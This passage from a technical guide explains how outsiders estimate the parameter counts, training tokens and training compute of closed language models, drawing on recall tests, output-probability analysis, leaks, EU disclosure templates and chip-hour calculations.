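Li replied that he had produced the paper in about four days with AI agents and released it knowing it was premature. He tried other combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

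Benjamin and Lawrence tried a smaller penalty that fitted the open models better than Li's original rule, but it gave closed-model sizes they thought were too low. A better fit on open models therefore doesn't settle which rule to use. Li's revised paper drops the penalty because that is the simplest choice, and it now estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This figure is an extrapolation, since only two of the model sizes used for calibration are at or above a trillion.

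Refusals are a problem under any of these rules. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. He thinks they fall because the later versions decline to answer more often, and he treats the estimates for those versions as lower bounds. That is a reasonable way to handle refusals, but the method can also overestimate a model's size, as it did with Nemotron.

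Letting a model reason before it answers can affect the estimate even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points higher with reasoning, which multiplies its estimated size by 12 on Li's line. The average gain was only about 2 points, but Li's main table uses the better score for each closed model.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models recall as depending on both a model's size and how often a topic appears in the training data. A developer that collected more text about obscure subjects would therefore appear to have a larger model than it does. One reader of Benjamin and Lawrence's post expected estimates to increasingly understate model size over time, because developers may see little commercial value in training on rare facts.

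#### Famous texts instead of rare facts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tried to reduce the effect of differences in training data by using texts that almost every developer will have included. He took fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 works, such as Hamlet and the Bible, and asked each model for the next word. On 19 dense models, every estimate for a held-out model was within a factor of 2 of the true parameter count.

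For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on total parameters. He halves the estimate from the fitted curve, compares the model with dense ones of known size, and takes the higher of the two results. The bound held for 15 of the 16 open models he tested, where it was between 11% and 60% of the true size. The exception is WizardLM-2. The curve put it at 302 billion parameters, which gives a bound of 151 billion, but Mixtral 8x22B, the model it is built on, has only 141 billion. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 at 176 billion, which would make the bound valid.

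Applied to closed models, the method gives lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The bound is also 111 billion for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Nikolić infers from this that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models. The bounds can't support that conclusion, because he gets the same 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters.

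#### From total to active parameters

In the 6ND rule, N is the number of active parameters, which neither recall method gives. In the open mixture-of-experts models mentioned so far, the active share ranges from about 3% in Trinity Large to 28% in WizardLM-2. Applying that range to Li's current figures for GPT-5.5 gives 45 billion to 4.2 trillion active parameters. Both extremes are unlikely, but even if the total were known exactly, the highest active count would be about 9 times the lowest.

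### Output probabilities

In 2024, two research groups showed how to find the exact width of some models from the outputs of their providers' interfaces. A model's output probabilities come from scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens, which the output layer calculates from a single list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers, and with enough detailed outputs, the researchers could count those ways.

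In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed the results. They also measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width but withheld it at OpenAI's request. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, estimates it at about 4,096.

A model's width alone is a poor guide to its parameter count. A dense model of the standard design with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, a common number for that width, has about 12 × 32 × 4,096² = 6.4 billion parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables. Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 9 billion, while the model's score on Li's test corresponds to roughly 250 billion. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been a mixture-of-experts model, in which case its width would be almost no help in estimating its total. DeepSeek-V3,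 a mixture-of-experts model, is narrower than Meta's dense Llama 3.1 70B, at 7,168 against 8,192, but has nearly ten times as many parameters.

OpenAI and Google restricted the interface features that the researchers had used. Most commercial providers no longer expose the full probabilities that such methods need, according to Nikolić, so the methods can't be used on most current models.

### Leaks and executives' remarks

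A leaked figure is only as good as its origin. Epoch AI applies its confidence classes to parameter counts as well as compute, and they can be adapted into a rough scale for leaks:

- Allow a factor of 3 if the developer or a senior executive gave the number for a released model.
- Allow a factor of 10 if a journalist attributes it to people with direct knowledge, or if it comes with details that outsiders can check.
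- Allow a factor of 31 if it comes from an anonymous post or has no traceable source. At that point it adds little to a guess based on similar models.

These factors apply to the quantity the speaker meant. If an executive gives a total parameter count, the estimator still has to allow for the unknown share of parameters that is active.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, said at an investor conference in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. The first figure belongs in the top class of evidence because it concerns released models and Musk was in a position to know. He almost certainly meant total parameters, though he did not say so, because a model with 3 trillion active parameters would be extremely expensive to run. The Grok 5 figure deserves less confidence because it described a plan.

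It helps to find a number's original source before grading it. The 9.7 trillion parameter figure for GPT-5.5 that spread on Twitter in 2026 came from Li's first regression, but a reader who saw it there could easily have mistaken it for a leak. The Decoder's figure of about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is Epoch AI's estimate, as the article states, so treating Epoch AI and The Decoder as two sources would count the same calculation twice.

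### Tests on closed models

Width is the only one of these quantities that a developer is known to have confirmed after outsiders measured it. Estimates of a closed model's size from its speed or price appear never to have been publicly checked against a figure the developer later disclosed. The recall methods have passed tests only on open models, which tend to be smaller than the leading closed ones.

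Musk's remark allows a partial check of Li's estimates. Li's revised paper, which came out after the remark, estimates 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. Both are about a third below Musk's figure and well within Li's range. GPT-4 provides a weaker check because its reported size of 1.8 trillion comes from a leak. Its score on Li's test corresponds to about 630 billion parameters, which is just over a third of the reported size and close to the edge of the range.

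Li's score-based estimate for GPT-4o is about 390 billion parameters, with a range that extends down to about 120 billion. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 200 billion and Nikolić's minimum of 111 billion. OpenAI has not published the true figure.

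## Estimating an undisclosed number of training tokens

The 6ND rule also requires D, the number of training tokens. Companies with closed models keep this number as private as the parameter count, but it is easier to guess because the token counts of comparable open models fall within a fairly narrow range. Of the 41 open releases that Islam and Zaman reviewed, 37 met the standard for disclosing data size, while two met the standard for disclosing the compute of the final run.

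### Dataset size is not the token count

A published figure may describe the text a developer collected or the text the model processed in training. Developers usually repeat their best sources, go through ordinary web text once and leave some of what they collected unused. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives the raw tokens, the number of passes and the resulting training tokens for each source, including sources with zero passes. An invented example in the same form shows how large the error can be:

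| Source | Tokens collected | Passes | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, good quality | 8 trillion | 1 | 8 trillion |
| Code | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 trillion |
| Mathematics and science | 0.5 trillion | 6 | 3 trillion |
| Web pages, poor quality | 15 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24.5 trillion | | 15 trillion |

With 100 billion active parameters, this run takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An estimator who used the 9.5 trillion distinct tokens in the training mix would get 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one who used all the tokens the developer collected would get 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would wrongly put the model over the EU threshold.

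The gap between dataset size and training tokens can be much larger in small experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a model on only the first 210 billion tokens of a 3.9-trillion-token dataset, so an estimate based on the dataset's size would be about 19 times the true figure.

For large models the gap is usually smaller, and it often arises because plans changed or a headline figure leaves out some stages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens but stopped at 6.4 trillion, which reduced the total across all stages from 9.8 trillion to 8.2 trillion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Hugging Face trained its small model SmolLM3 on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in later ones. SmolLM3's post-training data came to only 37.5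 billion distinct tokens, too few to matter here unless Hugging Face repeated them many times.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens with the model's own tokenizer, but the same text comes to more than 15 trillion with others. The 6ND rule requires the count from the model's own tokenizer, because that is the number of tokens the model processed. When an estimator borrows a count from another model, the difference in tokenizers can easily add an error of 20%.

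### Comparing a closed model with open ones

The table below gives training tokens for open models from 2024 to 2026. Most of the figures come from developers' own reports, including *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (2024), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Some are second-hand. Those for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), the one for a small Qwen3 model from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), and the one for LFM-2.5 from *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*.

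| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B | 2024 | 15 billion | Just over 8 trillion | 530 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | Several sizes | 18 trillion | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Qwen3 (small model) | 2025 | – | 36 trillion | – |
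| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 |
| LFM-2.5 1.2B | 2026 | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
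| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 360 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | – | 8.2 trillion | – |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 950 |

Open models from the same year are a good starting point for placing a closed model in this range. The 2026 models, excluding the tiny LFM-2.5, were trained on 8.2 to 33 trillion tokens, with a median of 20 trillion. Guessing 20 trillion for each would have been wrong by a factor of 2.4 at most. Older models are a worse guide because token counts have grown quickly. DeepSeek more than doubled its count between V3 and V4, and Alibaba went from 7 trillion to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and then to 36 trillion for Qwen3.

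The best comparison is a model from the same developer and generation with a known token count. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on only 3% more tokens than V4-Flash, although Pro has almost four times as many active parameters. This suggests that DeepSeek prepared one body of text and used nearly all of it for both models. If a company disclosed the token count for a small open model, the same count is a reasonable starting estimate for its closed model of the same generation.

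The open models may still be a biased sample. The richest closed developers can train on more tokens than most companies in the table, so their models probably belong in the upper half of the range or above it. However, they can also use their extra compute for more active parameters.

### The compute-optimal ratio

Before there were many recent models to compare, estimators often worked out D from the parameter count. They relied on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's error from its size and data. A common form is:

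error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants from the fit. For a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, and the predicted error is lowest where αA / N^α equals βB / D^β. If α and β are about equal, as DeepMind found in its 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, the best ratio of D to N is nearly the same at every scale. DeepMind put it at about 20 tokens per parameter.

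Researchers still use the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a yardstick. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes 50 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters as about 2.5 times the Chinchilla amount. The ratio appealed to estimators because substituting D = 20N into the 6ND rule gives 120N², so they needed only the parameter count.

The shortcut gave usable guesses while developers of the largest models were trying to get the best performance from a fixed amount of training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 8.1 trillion tokens, a little over half the true number. But it was never reliable for every model. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) already warned that model families differed in their ratio of model size to data, which could make comparisons by FLOP misleading.

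Chinchilla's ratio became a poor guide when developers began to care more about the cost of running a model. It minimises error for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the compute used to run the model after release. Suppose users will generate 100 trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model half the size would save 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train it on another 33 trillion tokens. Developers therefore train small models far past the compute-optimal point. *Train Once, Answer All* used about 7 times the Chinchilla number of training tokens to resemble real training.

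DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows the size of the error. It has 49 billion active parameters:

| Method | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per active parameter | 0.98 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Reported token count | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The scaling-law estimate is too low by a factor of 34. For LFM-2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, it would be too low by a factor of almost 1,200.

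DeepMind derived the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from dense models, so there is no good reason to apply it to the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. Doing so gives about the right figure for V4-Pro (20 × 1.6 trillion = 32 trillion tokens), but only by coincidence. The same calculation gives 5.7 trillion for V4-Flash, which was trained on 32 trillion.

Replacing the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter with a modern one doesn't help much either. Among the large 2026 models with known active parameter counts, the number of tokens per active parameter ranges from 360 to 2,500, a factor of about 7, while the token counts differ by a factor of only 2.6. Guessing D directly from the table is therefore better, and the old ratio is useful only as a rough lower limit for very large models. For example, a closed model with a trillion active parameters was probably trained on at least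 20 trillion tokens.

### Limits set by data

Public text can supply at least as many tokens as most of these models used. DatologyAI built its 20-trillion-token corpus entirely from public sources, although it used models to rephrase some of the text. NVIDIA promised in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) to release more than 10 trillion tokens of training data. A frontier developer with its own web crawler should be able to match either amount.

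Going far beyond that with new human text alone is harder. FineWeb2, a filtered public collection of non-English web pages, has about 3.7 trillion tokens in the 13 languages that DatologyAI used. Nvidia's latest collection of new code from GitHub added 173 billion tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra, less than 1% of the model's training total. A million licensed books of 100,000 tokens each would add 0.1 trillion tokens. They may be worth repeating, but even ten passes would add only 1 trillion.

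The stock of public text is a reason to doubt a guess of several hundred trillion tokens, but it is not a firm maximum, because developers can repeat text and add synthetic data. Nvidia included model-written versions of web pages in the largest part of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training mix, along with synthetic questions and answers. A developer can rewrite the same page in several ways, and each version adds to D. Images and video can add trillions more tokens.

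### Limits set by chips and time

If an estimator knows roughly how much compute was available, rearranging the 6ND rule gives the most tokens the developer could have used:

D = training compute / 6N

The token count for *Train Once, Answer All* is known, so it can be used to test this method. The researchers had eight H100s for 15 days, which could perform 1.0 × 10²² FLOP at peak speed. At 30–50% utilization, that is enough to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 340 to 570 billion tokens. The model was actually trained on 210 billion, so the calculation gives a valid upper limit but a poor estimate.

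For closed models, the same calculation is more useful for finding inconsistencies. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Elon Musk said it has 3 trillion parameters, presumably the total count. If 28% of them were active, the highest share among the open models in the previous section, D would be 91 trillion tokens. That is two and a half times the largest count in the table, and a smaller active share would make D larger still. If Epoch's compute estimate were three times too high, D would fall to a more ordinary 30 trillion. The usual guesses for tokens and active share therefore don't fit the central compute estimate, but the calculation can't show which figure is wrong, and xAI may have used far more data than other developers.

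Putting a value of D obtained this way back into the 6ND rule gives the original hardware-based estimate, because the parameter count cancels, so the result is not a second estimate.

### Leaks and official summaries

Token counts leak less often than model sizes. The best-known leak is GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens. The grading scale for leaked parameter counts also works for token counts, but the estimator has to ask as well whether the figure includes repeated tokens and which training stages it covers.

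The EU's disclosure rules might seem to solve the problem. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to publish a summary of its training content. The required form appears in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It does not require a token count. For text, a provider can tick one of three boxes:

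- less than 1 billion tokens
- 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens
- more than 10 trillion tokens

The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, and nearly all the large 2026 models in the table would fall in the top band, which has no upper limit. An estimator would therefore usually learn from a completed summary only that a frontier model's dataset had more than 10 trillion tokens. That figure is the size of the dataset rather than the number of training tokens, so it need not include repeated passes over the same data. The European Commission also lets providers leave out dynamic datasets.

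A provider may give an approximate size in another unit instead of ticking a box. If a company gave the size of its English text in bytes, estimators could divide by about 4 to get a rough token count. An earlier version, which the European AI Office (2025) proposed in January 2025, would have been much more useful to estimators because, under it, providers would have stated the number of tokens or bytes.

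### A range for a closed frontier model

A defensible 90% range for a closed frontier model released in 2026, with no better evidence about its data, is 15 to 80 trillion training tokens. The central estimate is about 35 trillion, close to DeepSeek-V4 and above the median of the open models. The lower end is about what Meta and DeepSeek used in 2024, and a leading developer is unlikely to have used much less two years later. The upper end is more than twice the largest count in the table, which leaves room for synthetic data, repeated data, images and video. The range is a judgment, since no closed developer has published a count that could test it. It does not cover reinforcement learning, which needs a separate estimate.

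This range is a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Epoch AI uses a much wider factor of 31 for guessed inputs, but that factor describes whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is most uncertain, which for a closed model is rarely dataset size.

The active parameter count is usually much less certain. Li's recall test gives total parameters within a factor of 3.2, and an active share anywhere between 3% and 28% adds a factor of about 3. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine as the root of the sum of squares:

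- Active parameters alone: a factor of about 5
- Active parameters and training tokens together: a factor of about 6

The token estimate contributes about a fifth of the total error, measured by squared logarithms. If an executive has disclosed the total parameter count, the combined error falls to a factor of 4 and the token estimate's share rises to more than a third. With a reliable active parameter count, nearly all the remaining error would come from the token estimate.

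## Calculating compute from chips, training time and utilization

A hardware-based estimate needs neither a parameter count nor a token count. It starts from the machines that did the work:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's rating for one chip, and utilization is the share of that peak that the training run achieved. Developers often publish the number of chips and the training time as a single figure, in chip-hours or chip-days.

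Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images pixel by pixel. OpenAI wrote that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 100 of Nvidia's V100 chips for 25 days or 250 chips for 10. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 30%:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

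OpenAI supplied only the chip-days, so Epoch AI had to choose the utilization and the peak speed, which for a V100 depends on the kind of arithmetic.

### Chips and seconds

The chip count should include only the chips used for the training run, which may be far fewer than the developer has. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a cluster of 24,000 chips, but Meta used at most 16,000 of them to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. Counting the whole cluster would inflate the estimate by a factor of 1.5.

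Developers sometimes add chips partway through a training run. The European Commission tells them to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. Suppose the run used 8,192 H100s for 30 days and then 16,384 for another 60, at 40% utilization throughout. The two periods used 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4.2 × 10²⁵ in total. Using the final chip count for all 90 days would give 5.0 × 10²⁵, which is 20% too high.

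For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. That works if all the chips ran for the same time at the same utilization. Otherwise, calculating each type's compute separately is safer.

A published training time may be a projection. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA, quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), gives a time of about 21 days for training the 65-billion-parameter version on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a speed of about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 chips. At that speed, uninterrupted training would take 20.8 days, so the 21-day figure leaves almost no time for interruptions.

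### Peak speed

A chip can multiply numbers faster when they are stored in fewer bits, so the estimator needs the chip's peak speed for the format used in training. Most early neural networks used 32-bit numbers, while large language models have mostly used the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16.

If the developer does not name the number format, Epoch AI's 2022 guide suggests assuming 32-bit for models trained before 2019 and 16-bit for later large models from companies, which have the staff and the financial incentive to use the faster arithmetic. It therefore assumed 16-bit for ImageGPT. At the V100's 32-bit speed of about 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, the same chip-days would give 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth of the published estimate.

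For current models, the usual uncertainty is whether training used 16-bit or 8-bit number formats. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. Erben and colleagues (2025) called 16-bit the industry standard, "at least publicly", and 8-bit promising. When a chip handles several formats at once, they recommend that regulators use the peak speed of the shortest one. They accept that this may overestimate the compute. Overestimating is reasonable for a safety threshold but a poor choice for a best guess.

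Utilization has to refer to the same number format as the peak speed. An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful FLOP/s is at 40% of its 16-bit peak and 20% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40% would double the estimate. The format in which a company runs a finished model doesn't show which format it was trained in. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advertises 8-bit and 4-bit formats for running Reflection's open mixture-of-experts model, but Reflection trained the model mainly in BF16, a 16-bit format.

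Chip makers also quote speeds that assume sparsity. Several recent chips can skip half of the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, which doubles their theoretical speed. Developers hardly ever train large models this way, so an estimator should use the figure without sparsity, which data sheets call "dense". On Nvidia's data sheets, an asterisk or footnote often marks the sparse figure. The two are easy to confuse for the H100, because 1,979 trillion FLOP/s is both its dense 8-bit speed and its sparse 16-bit speed. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense and need no change to the peak speed.

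The table gives manufacturers' dense ratings in trillions of FLOP/s. Versions of the same chip can differ by 10% or more, so if the developer names the exact version, its data sheet is a better source.

| Chip | Introduced | 16-bit | 8-bit (FP8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | – |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 |
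| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | – |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1,307 | 2,615 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 667 | 1,299 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

### What utilization measures

Utilization counts only the operations the model needs. If a developer reports training speed, an estimator can calculate it:

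utilization = 6 × N × tokens per second per chip / peak FLOP/s

For the LLaMA model above, 6 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) × 380 is 1.48 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 47.5% of an A100's peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* gives 49.5%. The difference roughly equals the operations attention adds when every pair of tokens is counted. NVIDIA's benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B also appears to use this full count, since its operations per token are 9% above the 6ND figure. Utilization figures for the same run can therefore differ by a few percent, depending on how attention is counted.

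Recomputation makes a bigger difference. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips that reached 57.8% of peak speed when repeated operations were counted and 46.2% when they weren't. Papers usually call the first figure "hardware FLOPs utilization" and the second "model FLOPs utilization". The formula uses model FLOPs utilization, and substituting the hardware figure would make this estimate 25% too high.

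The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display is the share of time the chip was running any program, however slowly, which is different from the utilization in the formula. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can show nearly 100%. If a company said its cluster ran at 95% utilization and an estimator put that figure into the formula, the result would typically be two or three times too high. The Commission's guidelines make this mistake easy, because their formula includes the "average percentage of GPU utilization" without defining it.

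### What lowers it

Memory is one limit on utilization. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times once it reaches the chip, but other steps do only a few operations on each number, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle while data arrives. Even in pure matrix multiplication, an H100 reaches at most about 794.5 trillion FLOP/s in practice, according to a figure quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). That is 80% of its rated 16-bit peak, so a higher figure claimed for 16-bit training on H100s almost certainly measures something other than utilization.

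Communication takes more time as runs use more chips. Thousands of chips each hold part of the model or work on part of the data, and they must exchange results at every step. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, it kept the total batch size the same. Each group of chips then had half as much work between exchanges, and utilization fell from 43% to 41%. Utilization was 38% with sequences of 131,072 tokens.

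Chips also sit idle while they wait for other chips. Meta split the model's layers into a pipeline of 16 stages, and the later stages are idle until the first batch of data reaches them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to working time as (stages − 1) / (slices × batches), where slices is the number of separate pieces of the model that each stage holds. With 16 stages, 8 slices and 16 small batches, waiting adds 12% to the working time. A single slow chip can also delay thousands of others.

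Failures also reduce the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Reflection's pre-training run had 103 restarts in 21.9 days. After a restart, it took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete the first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that the final model kept.

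Most published utilization figures leave out time lost to failures, while chip-hours usually include it. An estimator who has both figures should multiply the utilization by the share of time spent on useful training. For Llama 3.1 405B, 41% utilization × 90% useful time gives about 37%.

### Reported values and recommended ranges

The utilization figures below are for periods when the chips were running. *ALLaM* (2024), which covers the training of Arabic and English models, reports 135 to 167 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and its utilization figure is that range divided by the A100's peak. The figures for GPT-3 and LaMDA are from Epoch AI's 2022 guide.

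| Model or run | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100s | 25% |
| LaMDA | Google TPUs | 56.5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100s | 49% |
| Google run cited in *MLSYSIM* | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% |
| ALLaM | 128 to 1,024 A100s | 43–54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |

Three recommendations for utilization are in common use. The 2022 guide suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Epoch AI's current documentation gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% but cite the 2022 guide for it, so their range is not independent of the guide's figures. The guide's evidence could support any of these recommendations, since it includes a subjective estimate of 10% for a developer who doesn't optimise hard and a reported 62% for one Google system.

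These recommendations draw mostly on older runs. Beam's 21% is below the first two and barely within the third, and EngGPT2's developers also reported 21% in 2026. In a mixture-of-experts model like Beam, chips must send each token to the chips that hold its experts, and each expert processes fewer tokens. The model therefore does less arithmetic for the amount of data it moves, so low utilization is to be expected.

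### Running the method backwards

Analysts can check the recommended utilization ranges against a model whose operation count is known. Dividing that count by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed gives the utilization over the whole run, including time lost to failures.

#### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, reports 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. The total of 39.3 million on the same card also covers two smaller models. At peak 16-bit speed, the 405B model's hours would have been enough for:

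(3.084 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this model, which implies a utilization of 35%. Including attention operations raises the count to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the utilization to 37%, which matches Meta's reported 41% after reducing it by a tenth for lost time. The close match suggests that the GPU-hours include little besides this training run.

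An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have done well with any of the recommended values:

| Assumed utilization | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30–50% | 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20–60% | 2.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

#### Beam

Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s, a version of Nvidia's B300, for 21.9 days. At the peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip that Reflection uses, the chips could have done at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Attention adds about 2%. The implied utilization is 13%, well below the 21% that Reflection reports for steady running.

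Restarts explain most of the gap. Including the slow periods after each restart brings the 21% down to 18%, and multiplying by the 77% of time that produced lasting progress gives 14%.

Assuming the usual utilization of 30–50% would have put Beam's pre-training at 7.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.3 to 3.9 times the actual figure. The upper end would have put pre-training alone over the EU threshold, although it used a third of that threshold. The chip type, chip count and duration were all known exactly, so Epoch AI's factor of 3 for estimates that lack only utilization looks slightly too narrow for sparse models on new chips.

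#### gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI reports that training its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, but describes the amount of data only as "trillions of tokens". Without a token count, we can't calculate a single utilization figure, but we can work out which combinations of token count and utilization are plausible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* gives 5.1 billion active parameters, so each trillion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP.

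| Assumed utilization | Training compute | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of 16-bit peak, as for Beam | 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 32 trillion |
| 30% of 16-bit peak | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 73 trillion |
| 50% of 16-bit peak | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 122 trillion |
| 40% of 8-bit peak | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 196 trillion |

The largest token count among the open models in the previous section was 36 trillion. OpenAI may have used far more data than other developers, but a utilization as low as Beam's would explain the hours without that assumption. The hours may also include some post-training. For gpt-oss-120b, a utilization at the low end of the table seems more likely than the 30–50% that estimators normally use.

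#### A range for 2026

For a closed frontier model trained in 2026, a reasonable range for utilization is 15–50% of the 16-bit peak, averaged over the whole elapsed time, with a central value of about 27%. The lower end is a little above the figure for Beam because the largest developers have more experience of running big clusters. The upper end allows for 8-bit training, which can run much faster than 16-bit training. This range is a judgment based on few cases. Applying it to the reported hardware for GPT-6 Astra lowers the bottom of the earlier compute range from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and leaves the top at 1.2 × 10²⁷.

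### What the chip-hours include

The hardware method's main strength is that it counts all the work done on the chips. After pre-training Beam, Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, or about 294,000 chip-days, more than twice the 135,000 used for pre-training. An operation count based on the 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens omits this work entirely. During reinforcement learning, 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated attempts at tasks for every chip that updated the model. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does, so this phase needs its own utilization figure, which a later section discusses.

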